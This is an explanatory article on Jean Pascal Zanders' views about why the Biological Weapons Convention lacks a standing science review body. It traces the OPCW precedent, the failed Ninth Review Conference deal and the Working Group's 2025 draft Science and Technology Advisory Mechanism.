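# Jean Pascal Zanders on science and technology review under the Biological Weapons Convention

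## Why the Convention has no standing science review

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty page of the UN disarmament office (UNODA). By May 2025 it had 189 members. They agreed at the outset to consider new science when they reviewed the treaty, but they have never set up a standing body to do so. Science review, the members' assessment of scientific and technological developments that bear on the Convention, takes place in whatever time their diplomatic meetings leave for it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres counted the missing body among the treaty's weaknesses in a message to its members on 7 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological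 weapons* (2026).

Jean Pascal Zanders, a Belgian researcher on chemical and biological disarmament, has followed meetings of the Convention's members since 1996. According to the *Biography* on his own site, The Trench, he ran the chemical and biological warfare project at SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, from 1996 to 2003, directed the Geneva-based BioWeapons Prevention Project until 2008, and was a senior research fellow at the EU Institute for Security Studies in Paris until 2013. Since 2009 he has also attended treaty meetings as an expert with the Belgian and EU delegations, so he writes about them partly as a participant. He heads the chemical and biological weapons programme of Pugwash, an international network of scientists and scholars concerned with disarmament. In August 2026 he and four co-authors circulated a briefing note to the members in Geneva.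 In it they made a capacity for science review one of three pillars of a stronger treaty, along with institutions and verification, according to Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026).

### The ban and its gaps

Under Article I, each member undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban also covers weapons and delivery equipment for such agents. But under Article X, members promise each other the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, and undertake to apply the Convention without hampering one another's development. Hart and Trapp's *Science, Technology, and the Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) describes a long dispute over that promise, in which states of the Non-Aligned Movement,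 a large group of mostly developing countries, often call controls on technology transfers unjustified and discriminatory when the recipient is keeping to its obligations. Science review involves both articles because the same advance can be a weapons risk to some members and a technology that others want access to.

The treaty is five pages long. In *Marking 50 years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, Zanders (2025) attributed its brevity to the absence of verification. The drafters gave members no means of inspecting facilities or investigating an alleged attack, so they did not create an international organisation to oversee the treaty. Without one, the treaty had no formal decision-making bodies.

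The drafters provided for only one review conference, in Article XII. Five years after the Convention entered into force, the members were to meet, review how it was working, and take into account "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". When they met in 1980, they decided to hold another conference in 1986, and conferences have followed roughly every five years since. Every later reform has therefore depended on the members continuing to agree to hold the next conference.

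### A ban defined by purpose

Fifty years of new biology have not made the ban out of date, because whether an agent is legal depends on its purpose rather than on whether it appears on a list. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. It allows botulinum toxin to be used as a medicine, for example, but bans putting it in a warhead.

Zanders traced the rule's history in *A tale of two anniversaries and the future of biological weapons control*, an article in the July 2025 issue of *Trust & Verify*, the bulletin of VERTIC, a London research centre on verification. The victors of the First World War had to define a chemical weapon to take Germany's away, and in the Versailles Treaty they included the agent, the delivery system and the specialised equipment. In 1925 the United States proposed adding poison gases to a planned ban on the arms trade, and Poland added bacteriological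 warfare. Earlier talks had treated gas as a question of humanity in war, but a trade ban raised technical questions because negotiators had to decide which chemicals no one could sell, and most toxic chemicals also had ordinary industrial and commercial uses. They could not solve this problem, so they settled for the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession.

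The unsolved problem passed to League of Nations committees preparing the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 to 1934. The committees rejected a list of banned agents because science was moving too fast for anyone to keep it current. They also rejected thresholds of toxicity or lethality, which would not have separated weapons from very poisonous chemicals with legitimate uses. Definitions by chemical structure failed largely because chemists were likely to discover new compounds before long. The remaining option was to define the weapons by their purpose. A corrected British draft convention of April 1933 contained the first version of this rule, and the drafters of both the BWC and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) later built their definitions on it.

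The League's experts chose the criterion because it would cover discoveries they could not foresee, and so far it has. In September 2015, a scientific meeting in Warsaw reviewed the field ahead of the Convention's Eighth Review Conference. According to the Royal Society's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, the participants concluded that the technical barriers to acquiring and using a biological weapon had eroded significantly since the previous conference in 2011, but they found no development that the treaty would fail to cover. Biology has advanced a long way since 2015, but the finding about coverage should still hold because it depends on how the criterion works, not on the science of a particular year.

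If new agents are already illegal as weapons, the purpose of science review is to keep the members' shared understandings up to date rather than to decide what to ban. These understandings cover how the rule applies to techniques that the drafters never saw, and whether national laws, annual declarations and any future inspections still fit the way people do biology. Review matters because a rule that covers everything in principle is not much help to officials who cannot tell when someone has broken it. Hart and Trapp called the general purpose criterion the legal mechanism that keeps the ban relevant, and complained that members had given too little attention to putting it into practice. They reported that some officials found it hard to picture how research, or the use of a new technique, could break the treaty at all, particularly outside a traditional state weapons programme.

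### The obstacles

Zanders cited a count by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research of 20 organisations and treaties with some mechanism for science review. In 2021 he wrote a three-part series on why the BWC is not among them. The first part, published on The Trench as *‘Within the next 5 to 10 years, it would probably be possible…’*, takes its title from a 1969 forecast. The US Department of Defense told a committee of Congress that scientists would probably soon be able to make an infective microbe different in important respects from any known one. This worry contributed to the US decision that year to give up its offensive biological weapons programme. The treaty's negotiators therefore had genetic engineering in mind when they wrote Article XII, but they created no institution that could act on a review's findings.

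Zanders separates two kinds of agreement that a science body would need. External consensus is agreement among states that the treaty needs such a body. Internal consensus comes afterwards and concerns the body's membership, tasks, rules and money. In 2021 he thought states could bridge their differences over format and financing, but he had doubts about external consensus. The first was about what the treaty's members would attach the new body to and how they would keep it there.

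Because the BWC is already in force, members would need either an amendment or a supplementary agreement to create a standing science review. They fear that amending one article would invite demands to amend others. In 1996 Iran proposed adding an explicit ban on use to the title and Article I. It had good grounds, because the BWC relies on the Geneva Protocol to forbid biological warfare, and the weak international response to Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran in the 1980s had damaged the Protocol's standing. The other members still refused to amend the text, and agreed instead to record a wider understanding of Article I that included use. Members can therefore adjust what the treaty means without rewriting it, as a science review would require, but such an understanding does not create a staff or a budget.

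The Convention's members also tried to negotiate a supplementary agreement. Between 1996 and 2001 the Ad Hoc Group, which was open to all members, worked on a legally binding protocol that would have added verification and created an international organisation. The general purpose criterion complicated this work. Inspectors need lists of pathogens to know what states must declare, but some negotiators worried that governments would come to read such lists as the limits of the ban. The last draft, from May 2001, included a clause stating that its list was not exhaustive and that unlisted agents remained relevant.

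That same draft contained ten references to a Scientific Advisory Board, modelled in many respects on the one in the chemical weapons treaty. But it said only that the new organisation's conference of members "may direct" its director-general to establish the board. Zanders concluded that the negotiators never came close to agreeing on the principle, and that the protocol talks are not a useful precedent for a science body. The wording could also mean that the negotiators wanted the board and only postponed its terms of reference, since they had already settled that its experts should be independent and chosen on a wide geographic basis. Either way, they left the decision to the new organisation, which never came into being because the talks collapsed in 2001.

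Zanders added a less obvious reason for the failure, which is the strength of the norm against biological weapons. Companies and laboratories feel comfortable under it because they see their own work as nowhere near a violation, so they have little reason to help design new rules. The chemical industry had been deeply involved in negotiating the chemical weapons treaty, but in the Ad Hoc Group the scientific and industrial communities clearly preferred the regulation they already had.

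Even if the members agreed in principle, they would have very few occasions to decide anything. As early as 1986 some of them made modest proposals for a standing or interim committee, which the Non-Aligned Movement opposed. From 2003 the members held yearly meetings between review conferences, and after 2011 science became a fixed item on the agenda, but these meetings cannot take substantive decisions about it. Several delegations have suggested giving the annual meeting of all members some power to make decisions. Iran has consistently opposed this, and because the members act by consensus, its opposition has been enough to block the change. Members of the chemical weapons treaty meet every year in a conference that adopts a programme and a budget and can vote by majority. Their organisation carries on with its daily work when a five-yearly review fails, whereas a failed BWC review conference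 can leave the members without a work programme.

The consensus rule can also undo earlier agreements. The members carry agreed language over from one review conference to the next, and a state that no longer likes a clause can propose to delete it or to add words that change its meaning. If the others want a final document, they may have to give up the clause. Zanders calls the result "consensus by deletion" and gives the Seventh Review Conference, in 2011, as an example. An agreement on science review could be lost in the same way at any later review conference, and these are held every five years.

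At each review conference, the members must renew the mandate, staffing and funding of the treaty's small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit. The Sixth Review Conference created the unit in December 2006, and it opened in Geneva the following August with a staff of three, according to UN Geneva's *NEW UNIT CREATED TO COMBAT BIOLOGICAL WEAPONS* (2007). The Eighth Review Conference in 2016 ended with a procedural report but no final declaration or decisions, so a special meeting the next year had to settle a new work programme and a budget that included the unit's operating funds.

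Zanders takes this as proof that members can nullify any institution they set up. They have the legal power to do so, but the unit survived the failure of 2016 and was still at work in 2025, when Zanders credited it with considerably improving what members do under the treaty. A science body with a renewable mandate might be just as durable, but it would have trouble planning beyond the next conference, even though its task would be to look ahead.

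### Whether a disarmament treaty can keep up

In a chapter for Shang, Zhang and Dando's *Essentials of Biological Security* (2024), a textbook for life scientists, Zanders considered the wider question of whether disarmament treaties can respond to scientific and technological developments. He answered with a qualified yes in the conclusions, which he reprinted in The Trench's *Falling between the Cracks and by the Sides*. He argued that the treaties can cover past, present and future agents because of the general purpose criterion. The criterion also lets the treaties run without an end date, so members have to keep watching science and adjusting their understanding of the provisions. He considered formal changes to the text close to hopeless, because the pace and scope of scientific and technological change would make them obsolete before negotiators had finished.

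The rest of his answer lies outside the treaties. Zanders compares putting them at the centre to a geocentric model of the universe. Research and industry have spread across many countries, and companies, universities and international bodies now make decisions that states can regulate but no longer control. Over the same years, many of these actors began helping with prevention. Health agencies watch for disease, customs services and export control groups watch shipments, Interpol deals with crime, and professional bodies write codes of conduct. Zanders thinks this overlap has "likely" made the ban more resilient to new technology. He is right to hedge, since he offers no case in which one of these actors caught something the treaty had missed.

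If he is correct, the lack of a science body is less dangerous than it looks from Geneva, but it still causes problems. The chemical weapons treaty has a technical secretariat and a science board to prepare decisions, whereas BWC delegates have no comparable bodies to screen what reaches them. Interested parties bring the controversies of their own fields to meetings, and members debate epidemics, new research methods or one alarming experiment without establishing how these relate to disarmament.

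Zanders draws on earlier negotiations over gas to show that how delegates frame a subject can decide the outcome. In Washington in 1922, diplomats who treated gas as a humanitarian matter came close to legalising its use against soldiers. Three years later, diplomats who approached it through trade raised the questions that eventually produced a workable definition. For the BWC, he suspects that the harder task is to agree on what members are trying to prevent. In the *Trust & Verify* article, he asked whether they still have in mind the battlefields of the World Wars and the Cold War, the mass-casualty terrorism that people feared in the 1990s, assassinations, sabotage of a laboratory, or techniques that weaken a population's immune system without spreading a germ. An advance that matters greatly for one of these may be irrelevant to another, so a science body could not rank its findings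 without an agreed picture of the threat.

Participants at a Pugwash meeting that Zanders helped to open in October 2025 came to a similar view. Pugwash (2025) reported that they advised against following the latest scientific hype and the threat projections that come with it. They wanted analysts to ask whether developments as a whole undermine the assumptions behind the treaties, and to keep considering older weapon technologies, which are still useful for assassination, sabotage and small wars.

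## The chemical weapons precedent and the Ninth Review Conference

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, has had a working Scientific Advisory Board since 1998. Zanders traced the board's origins in *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, the second part of his 2021 series on The Trench. He used the history to show that states can reach external consensus on the need for a science board, and commit themselves to one, years before they reach internal consensus on its details.

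### How the OPCW got its board

Negotiators finished the chemical weapons treaty in 1992, 21 years after the BWC and in much better conditions. The Cold War was over, the 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty had opened the way to on-site inspections, and the heavy use of gas in the Iran-Iraq war had made the subject urgent. The negotiators had already decided to verify the destruction of stockpiles, inspect parts of the chemical industry, and create an organisation to do both, so a science board was a small addition.

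France first proposed a scientific advisory council in 1987, in the Geneva committee that was drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention. It argued that new science could make the treaty hard to implement, but left the rest of the proposal vague. The draft treaty was still so incomplete that nobody had grounds for a fundamental objection. Two years later France argued instead that science was universal and stood above cultural differences and national interests, so a scientific body could give members an objective assessment. Negotiators did not need to settle in 1989 whether scientists are that impartial, but the question came back after the treaty took effect, when members had to protect the advisory board's independence from governments and from the OPCW's own decision-making bodies.

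As the talks went on, experts from universities, research institutes and industry joined many delegations to advise on destroying weapons and inspecting factories. By the end, according to Zanders, every negotiating country accepted that the new organisation would need scientific advice, and this agreement was the external consensus.

The same experts brought more detailed ideas about what the board should do and for whom, which gave delegations more to disagree about. Zanders cites Katie Smallwood's doctoral dissertation on expert advice in the chemical weapons treaty, which describes how the drafters' vagueness became deliberate at this point. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. Each delegation can accept a text because each can read its own meaning into it. Here the ambiguity concealed a dispute over whether the board would be controlled by the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's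 secretariat, or by the member states, acting through their annual conference and a smaller Executive Council. The final text told the Director-General to set up the board and appoint its members in consultation with the states, and left the board's terms of reference for later.

A Preparatory Commission of signatory states had from January 1993 to April 1997 to write those terms but failed. The vague wording was no longer enough, and the old differences over the Director-General's role resurfaced. When the treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997, the board it required had no terms of reference. Members adopted them on 5 December that year.

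### What forced a decision

Zanders explains why the members managed in seven months what the commission had failed to do in four years. The treaty text required the board to exist, so they could not drop it. Their first conference, in May 1997, appointed a Director-General, who probably already had questions for the board and whose staff could help with drafting. The conference also gave each unfinished matter to a facilitator, who had to submit a draft decision to the second conference in December. Meanwhile, the Executive Council, with 41 states from five regional groups, met monthly and monitored the facilitators' progress. Once they had a deadline, members spent less time on political positions and more on legal, organisational and budgetary questions.

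They also kept the board's costs low. The OPCW's budget covered travel and daily allowances for one meeting a year, and any further meeting had to be held at no cost to the organisation. The internal consensus was still provisional. At its first session, in September 1998, the board decided to review its own terms of reference, and the members amended them in 2004.

Zanders also mentions that Iran, Pakistan and Russia, which had all been important in the earlier talks, had not ratified the treaty in time to attend the first conference. This makes the precedent less encouraging, because all three are members of the BWC and any one of them can block a decision there. Zanders does not estimate how much their absence helped, so the case cannot show how much of the agreement came from the deadline and how much from having fewer difficult parties present.

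The BWC faced none of these pressures in 2021. Its text did not require a science body, and there was no Director-General to draft proposals and no council to negotiate them in advance. A missed deadline had no consequences, since the members could return to the matter five years later. In the third part of the series, published on The Trench as *Staring at disarmament’s Rubik Cube*, Zanders wrote that there was "simply no rack to hang a mechanism on". He expected that states would first have to bargain over whether they needed a science mechanism at all, and that the bargain would have to include other things some of them wanted.

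### A survey with 39 supporters

States have proposed science bodies for the BWC since its first review conference. Argentina suggested a system of periodic evaluation in 1980. The Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany proposed a group of scientific experts in 1986, the European Union proposed an advisory panel in 2001, and twelve Latin American states proposed regular meetings of government experts in 2006. In *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021) collected these proposals for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). They also invited all 183 members at the time to answer a survey.

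Forty-two states replied, and 39 called a science review mechanism essential or important. Two considered it somewhat important and one considered it not important. Those three said a science mechanism was not justified without a verification mechanism, or before the members had created an institutional mechanism for Article X, the provision on peaceful cooperation.

The result is limited evidence of the members' views because the survey was voluntary and anonymous, fewer than a quarter of the members answered, and the report warned that the replies were not statistically representative. The supporters also disagreed about the mechanism's scope and membership. Sixteen of 17 respondents from the Non-Aligned Movement thought it important or essential for the mechanism to address international cooperation, compared with seven of 16 from the Western Group. Twenty-three states preferred a limited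 number of participants, and 12 wanted some form of open participation.

Zanders doubted others' interpretation of the reported convergence of views. It could mean that more states accepted the need for a mechanism, or only that their ideas about its design had become more similar. He saw no sign yet of the political will to agree that the mechanism was necessary. The single "not important" response was also hard to interpret. It might have meant that the proposal would fail, since one state could block it, but a state that cares little about science review might also consent in exchange for something it values more. The survey could not settle this because its questions covered how science review related to each of the other issues separately, not how states ranked the issues against one another.

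### What each side wanted in return

Zanders suspected that the unnamed state was Iran. In a December 2015 paper, Iran had argued that monitoring science was a task for an authorised body, that the Convention had not created one, and that members could consider doing so through a legally binding agreement. Zanders took this to mean that Iran would accept no science mechanism without a treaty organisation like the one in the failed protocol. Iran also objected to how Western states used the term "dual use" (for biology with both peaceful and hostile applications), which it saw as an excuse to deny technology to others. At the 2016 review conference, Iran forced the removal of many passages on future work, against the wishes of many other non-aligned states.

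Revill and colleagues give a slightly different picture. They list Iran among the states that had submitted papers on science review, and cite a 2016 paper in which Iran called for reviews to promote cooperation and the sharing of know-how. Iran may therefore have objected to a review that brought it no technology and no binding treaty, rather than to review itself. If so, other states could have won its consent, but only with major concessions.

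The Non-Aligned Movement's demands were also about Article X. Venezuela presented them on the group's behalf in November 2020, in an online meeting organised by the Implementation Support Unit. The group wanted a Cooperation Committee to promote and monitor peaceful exchanges, a procedure for settling disputes, and a promise by all members never to restrict the relevant trade. It did not mention science review. Zanders recognised the committee from the 2001 draft protocol, where most Western states had accepted it reluctantly in return for verification. He thought members could not possibly agree on both the principle and the details of such a committee by the end of the review conference. He saw little room for a deal unless the group was making an opening bid.

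The United States had the clearest idea of what science review should do. It wanted members to identify worrying advances, assess the risk that someone would use them for weapons, and find ways to manage that risk while protecting the benefits. Zanders thought this clarity might lose the proposal support, though it could also be an advantage. It left no constructive ambiguity that would let other states read their own interests into the text. The focus on misuse also excluded purposes that rival proposals had left open, and it tied the mechanism to the ban in Article I and to Article III, which forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons. Non-aligned states were likely to reject the link with Article III because they had long objected to controls on technology transfer.

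Zanders still saw a possible deal, because science review and Article X were the two subjects on which states were asking for a formal mechanism and extra staff, and different groups of states cared about each. The United States had already proposed a new post in the Implementation Support Unit to help with Article X, which he called a significant step towards external consensus. But another American presentation had described cooperation largely in terms of private investment, intellectual property and voluntary transfers, and he warned that pressing this view could spoil the deal.

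Opposition could also come from an unexpected country, and Zanders ended his forecast by warning that "it takes only one to ruin the opportunity". In 2011 Spain had blocked a modest increase in the unit's budget at the end of the review conference, although the European Union had a common position and Spain had not objected beforehand.

### The Ninth Review Conference

The conference met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022, ten months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia was accusing the United States of involvement with biological weapons laboratories there, which Washington and Kyiv denied. Even so, the conference nearly agreed on the deal Zanders had described. Mackby and Katakam (2023), in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, reported that a draft of 15 December would have established both mechanisms and described how they would operate. Mackby was leading a project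 to create a scientific body for the Convention and so was not a neutral observer, but the conference president also confirmed how far the science proposal had advanced.

The draft's measures for Article X were an advisory group, a database to match offers of help with requests, and a voluntary trust fund. The science board would have combined the two models that had divided the survey's respondents, with an advisory group open to all members and a smaller reporting committee. The Implementation Support Unit would have gained one staff member for each mechanism. Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, who led the talks on science, had spent months working with delegates on the board's terms of reference and rules of procedure. The United States had accepted a cooperation body, which it had previously opposed because it feared that some countries would use it to attack export controls.

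Both mechanisms were gone from the draft a day later. The conference president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, said in Arms Control Today's *Assessing the Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2023) that some countries "couldn't join the consensus" on them, but declined to name any. Mackby and Katakam noted that Iran had long opposed a science body but did not report that it cast the deciding objection. The outcome is therefore consistent with Zanders' suspicion about Iran but does not confirm it. The public disagreement on the final day was over a different part of the document, the article-by-article review of the treaty, which Bencini said he had to drop because Russia wanted language that the United States could not accept.

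The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records what remained. The members decided "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism that would review relevant science and advise them. They used almost the same words for a mechanism on Article X. The new Working Group was to make recommendations on both. The Implementation Support Unit received one new post instead of two, and only until 2027.

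Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on the Convention's meetings, called the result "consensus by deletion" combined with "consensus by deferral" in CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). The members had passed the main decisions on to the Working Group, and in CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) he asked whether the same disagreements would reappear there. UNIDIR's *What's Next?* (2023) judged that both mechanisms had survived "only in a far weaker form".

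### Whether the members agreed that they need a body

Zanders was right that science review and Article X would move together. Both mechanisms entered the draft, lost their substance and reached the final document in matching paragraphs. He was also right that agreement on design would not be enough, since members had a detailed plan for the science board but still failed to create it. He had been more doubtful about a cooperation body, yet the draft included one, with American support, the day before the conference ended. The Non-Aligned Movement's demands evidently left more room for bargaining than he had feared, at least for most of the group. Bencini said the vast majority of its members had worked cooperatively with Western countries on Article X.

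The draft of 15 December would have given the BWC the kind of external consensus that produced the OPCW's board. It established the mechanism and left the Working Group to recommend its mandate, composition and financing. The final document instead requires the Working Group to make its recommendations first, "in order for this mechanism to be established", so the mechanism will exist only if every member accepts the details.

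That wording postpones external consensus, though it narrows the question, because the members agreed on the mechanism's general purpose and no state, Iran included, blocked the paragraph. But a government that wanted a science board as soon as possible could accept the text, and so could one that believed only a binding treaty could create it, since the Working Group's mandate covers "possible legally-binding measures". The 2022 drafters used constructive ambiguity about whether there would be a board at all, a larger matter than who would control it, which the drafters of the chemical weapons treaty left open in 1992.

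The episode also raises a problem for Zanders' two stages. He had written that states would not converge on the mechanism's purpose and functions until all of them had accepted the need for it, but Gjorgjinski and the delegates developed much of the design first. This order makes sense when every member has a veto, because a reluctant state has good reason to see the details before it accepts the principle. The chemical weapons negotiators could accept the principle early because the board was one item in a large treaty that they wanted for other reasons.

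The conference also did not apply the kind of pressure that had produced a decision in 1997. It gave the Working Group 15 days of meetings a year and urged it to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", but set no consequence for finishing late. The group, like the conference, would decide by consensus. Its report would go to the Tenth Review Conference, due by 2027, or to an earlier special conference if members requested one.

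Zanders has written little about the outcome of the Ninth Review Conference. He posted his disappointment on the day the 2016 conference ended, but his latest post filed under review conferences is The Trench's *Statement to Biological Weapons Convention Preparatory Committee* (2022), a text by several organisations and experts that he endorsed that April, months before the conference met. His closest comment on the outcome came in a November 2024 talk in Brussels, published as The Trench's *Aiming for a future verification system for the BTWC*. He described "a new buzz" and hope that the members might decide on mechanisms before the Tenth Review Conference, though he said the mood did not match the high expectations of 1996. He also pointed to a clause in the 2022 decision that leaves untouched the old mandate of the Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated the failed protocol. He warned that some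 states might insist on negotiating under that mandate instead of a new one.

Zanders recorded in *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026) that the Working Group failed to finish its report in December 2025. The members gave the group three more week-long sessions in 2026.

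## The science advisory mechanism drafted in the Working Group

The Working Group, which first met in March 2023, had a much wider task than designing a science body. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists the seven topics in the group's mandate: cooperation under Article X, science and technology, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, assistance to members facing a biological attack, and the treaty's organisation and finances. The group had 60 days of substantive meetings over four years to cover these topics and the two mechanisms left over from the 2022 review conference.

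The Working Group spent few of those days on science. At the two-week session of August 2025, it discussed science on the 13th and 14th, after two days on cooperation, according to Disarmament Awareness Day's *20th Meeting, 6th Session of the Working Group* (2025). CBW Events reported that the group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, left both mechanisms out of the text he circulated for that session and dealt with them on a parallel track. Members also wrote little on the subject. In *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Forman, Stevance and Popovici (2025) counted eight working papers from five members since August 2023. They wrote for an expert group of the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific unions and academies, which was advising the diplomats in charge of the science talks.

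### The draft of October 2025

Meyer issued a draft final report on 1 October 2025. One annex is a draft decision, complete except for a few blanks, that a conference of the members could adopt to create a Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism. The mechanism would assess developments that might help someone break the treaty or help members carry it out. It would also advise on the governance of science, on education and on codes of conduct. The decision's opening paragraphs rule out any authority over policy for the mechanism.

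The draft keeps the two-part structure of 2022. Every member could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which could have up to 189 people. A review conference would appoint up to 25 experts to a smaller Reporting Committee from members' nominees. Experts on both bodies would not represent their governments, and would generally serve for three years, renewable once. For a question that needed deeper study, the mechanism's chairperson could propose a temporary working group of up to 15 people, including outsiders if they were citizens of a member state. The proposal would go through unless any member objected.

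Governments would also control the choice of topics. A review conference would set broad themes by consensus, and the annual meeting of all member states could assign specific topics within them. Member states and the mechanism itself could suggest topics. But the experts would also prepare a broad study of new science for each review conference, in which they could raise matters nobody had assigned.

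The two bodies would work in a yearly cycle. The Review Group would meet for four days, within 90 days of the annual meeting, and write a general review of the assigned topics. The Reporting Committee would then hold two three-day meetings and turn the review into a report with findings and recommendations. Both documents would go to the next annual meeting. An advance outside the year's topics would probably also have to wait for that meeting, unless members accepted a temporary working group on it.

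Each body would adopt its reports by consensus, but the reports would have to include minority views. An expert who disagreed could still block a report, but would have less reason to do so because the report would record the disagreement.

Members' regular dues would pay for the meetings and for the Reporting Committee's participation costs. Funding is not guaranteed for the Review Group's experts, although they could attend online. The draft is inconsistent about staff. The science annex adds three full-time posts to the Implementation Support Unit for the science mechanism alone, whereas another annex adds three for the whole package, including the parallel mechanism on Article X.

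The mechanism's mandate would lapse unless the next review conference renewed it. In the same report, Meyer proposed that the Implementation Support Unit should continue unless members decided otherwise. His proposals would have freed the unit from the five-yearly renewal that Zanders had criticised, but imposed the same requirement on the new science body.

The draft refers to "emerging and converging technologies" without naming artificial intelligence or any other enabling technology, such as gene editing. Like the general purpose criterion, this wording should not go out of date. It also means that the experts would consider AI only if the members agreed on a theme broad enough to include it, or if the experts took it up in their five-yearly study.

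### Scientific advice and a trial run

The International Science Council's group had worked from a December 2024 version of the same two-body design, which it accepted. The group mostly advised on how the bodies should operate, and the October draft fell short of that advice on several points.

Forman and colleagues warned that a mechanism tied to yearly or five-yearly decisions might not keep pace with the science. They suggested that the Review Group score possible topics from one to five on criteria such as relevance to the treaty, technical maturity, urgency, potential for weaponisation and potential benefit. The highest-scoring topics would go to the Reporting Committee. The draft has no such procedure. They also wanted the chair and vice-chairs to be able to return badly framed questions to the governments that asked them, so that the experts would not have to settle political disputes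 presented as scientific questions.

Their most useful warning was that, in a forum as political as the BWC, governments may accept or reject a minority view according to the nationality of the expert who holds it. They advised the mechanism to report unresolved questions without identifying the dissenters' countries, or to attach an agreed level of confidence to each finding. The October draft requires minority views but does not say whether they should be anonymous. Anonymity matters most in the Review Group, where each government would nominate one person and readers could easily mistake a named objection for a national position. Speakers at a Geneva event described in UNIDIR (2026) also favoured recording dissent openly in the final report, which they thought was often more useful than forcing agreement. The two recommendations are compatible if the report describes the disagreement without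 naming the dissenters.

The Council's group also considered what would happen to a report after publication. At the OPCW, the Director-General responds to each Scientific Advisory Board report in an official document, pointing out what matters for current policy. The BWC has no such official, so the group proposed that a respected figure from the UN disarmament office do this. Under the draft, the reports would go to the annual meeting, but nobody would have to respond.

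The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 national academies, had already tested the two-body design together with the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. It published the results in *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024). The organisers chose AI in the life sciences as the topic and kept it broad so that the larger body would narrow it down.

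They simulated that larger body online on 14 November 2023, holding morning and afternoon sessions with identical agendas so that experts in distant time zones could take part. A smaller group met in Trieste, Italy, in late February 2024 to discuss the narrower questions. Participants played the chair, vice-chairs, rapporteurs and Implementation Support Unit, and wore name tags that identified them as individuals rather than by country. A scientific adviser drafted the report overnight, and the group revised it several times. The organisers thought a real board would need about a month for this.

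They concluded that the two-part structure was more than a political compromise, because the open body had identified and refined the questions and the small one had examined them in depth. They also found that the topic required expertise well beyond the life sciences, including social science. They had relied on their own contacts among academies and diplomats to find the right people.

These results are encouraging, but the test was easy. The organisers invited experts based on their scientific credentials and balanced region, gender and career stage, whereas governments would nominate the experts under the October draft. No government had a stake in the outcome in Trieste, and the organisers, who supported the idea of a mechanism, evaluated their own exercise. They did not run a single body on the same topic for comparison, so they could not measure how much the second stage added. The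 exercise does show that scientists from many countries can produce an agreed report on AI and biology in this format without government interference. It also suggests a practical problem for the real mechanism. If each member nominates one expert in a "relevant" field, the Review Group could consist largely of biologists and have to look elsewhere for people who understand AI.

### Zanders on modules and a testbed

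Zanders commented on the October draft later that autumn in The Trench's *Biological weapons*, which expanded on remarks he had made at a seminar in Almaty, Kazakhstan. He thought the Working Group was close to approving the draft. In his reading, members had adopted a modular approach. They had picked out areas where they could agree soon, such as science advice and cooperation, and left others to develop further, such as verification, for which the draft proposed only another working group. Each module would have its own mandate, rules and tools.

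Zanders argued that members would eventually have to combine the modules into a single institution. They would then need to align mandates and decision-making procedures negotiated separately, and transfer some of them to the new organisation's governing bodies. A permanent secretariat could prepare decisions continuously, replacing talks among all members that stop for months at a time. He expected the process to last beyond the 2027 review conference and most likely beyond the one after it.

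The October draft gives some support to his concern about fit. The cooperation mechanism would have a steering group of 20 member states, while the science committee would have 25 individuals serving in a personal capacity. The steering group is supposed to coordinate with the science mechanism to find discoveries that open new areas for cooperation, but the science annex places no matching duty on the science mechanism.

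Kazakhstan, by contrast, had started with a plan for a whole institution. In September 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev proposed to the UN General Assembly an International Agency for Biological Safety, based on the BWC and accountable to the UN Security Council. Many states welcomed the idea, but Tokayev did not make clear in his speech whether the agency would belong to the treaty or become another UN body, overlapping with the World Health Organization. Kazakhstan revised the plan over the next four years and changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name, which tied it more closely to the Convention. In November 2024 it submitted a draft statute with a preamble and 24 articles, and a paper on how the agency could absorb the mechanisms the Working Group was discussing.

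Zanders thought this much detail was a liability. Members were still deciding what functions they wanted, and a nearly finished treaty left little room to negotiate. As the plan became more elaborate, it risked dropping out of the Geneva talks.

He suggested turning it into a testbed. Kazakhstan would invite scientists, academics and civil society researchers to write blueprints and studies on aspects of a future organisation, then combine the best into one or more models that took account of the latest ideas from Geneva. It would circulate them as technical reports instead of working papers, so that other governments could study them without feeling obliged to take a position. The researchers could also work on verification by asking why the treaty needs it, what to verify, how to verify it and who should do so. Canada had done something similar during the chemical weapons negotiations,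 for example in a 1987 study of an international verification organisation.

The idea needs no consensus and costs little, and the simulation in Trieste had already shown on a small scale that outsiders can try out an institution before governments agree to create it. Written studies would also remain available after the diplomats who read them change posts. Richard Guthrie observed in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that perhaps only a handful of the delegates had attended the briefings on science advice held before the 2022 conference. The others who attended had moved to other posts, and he thought the loss was obvious in some of the speeches.

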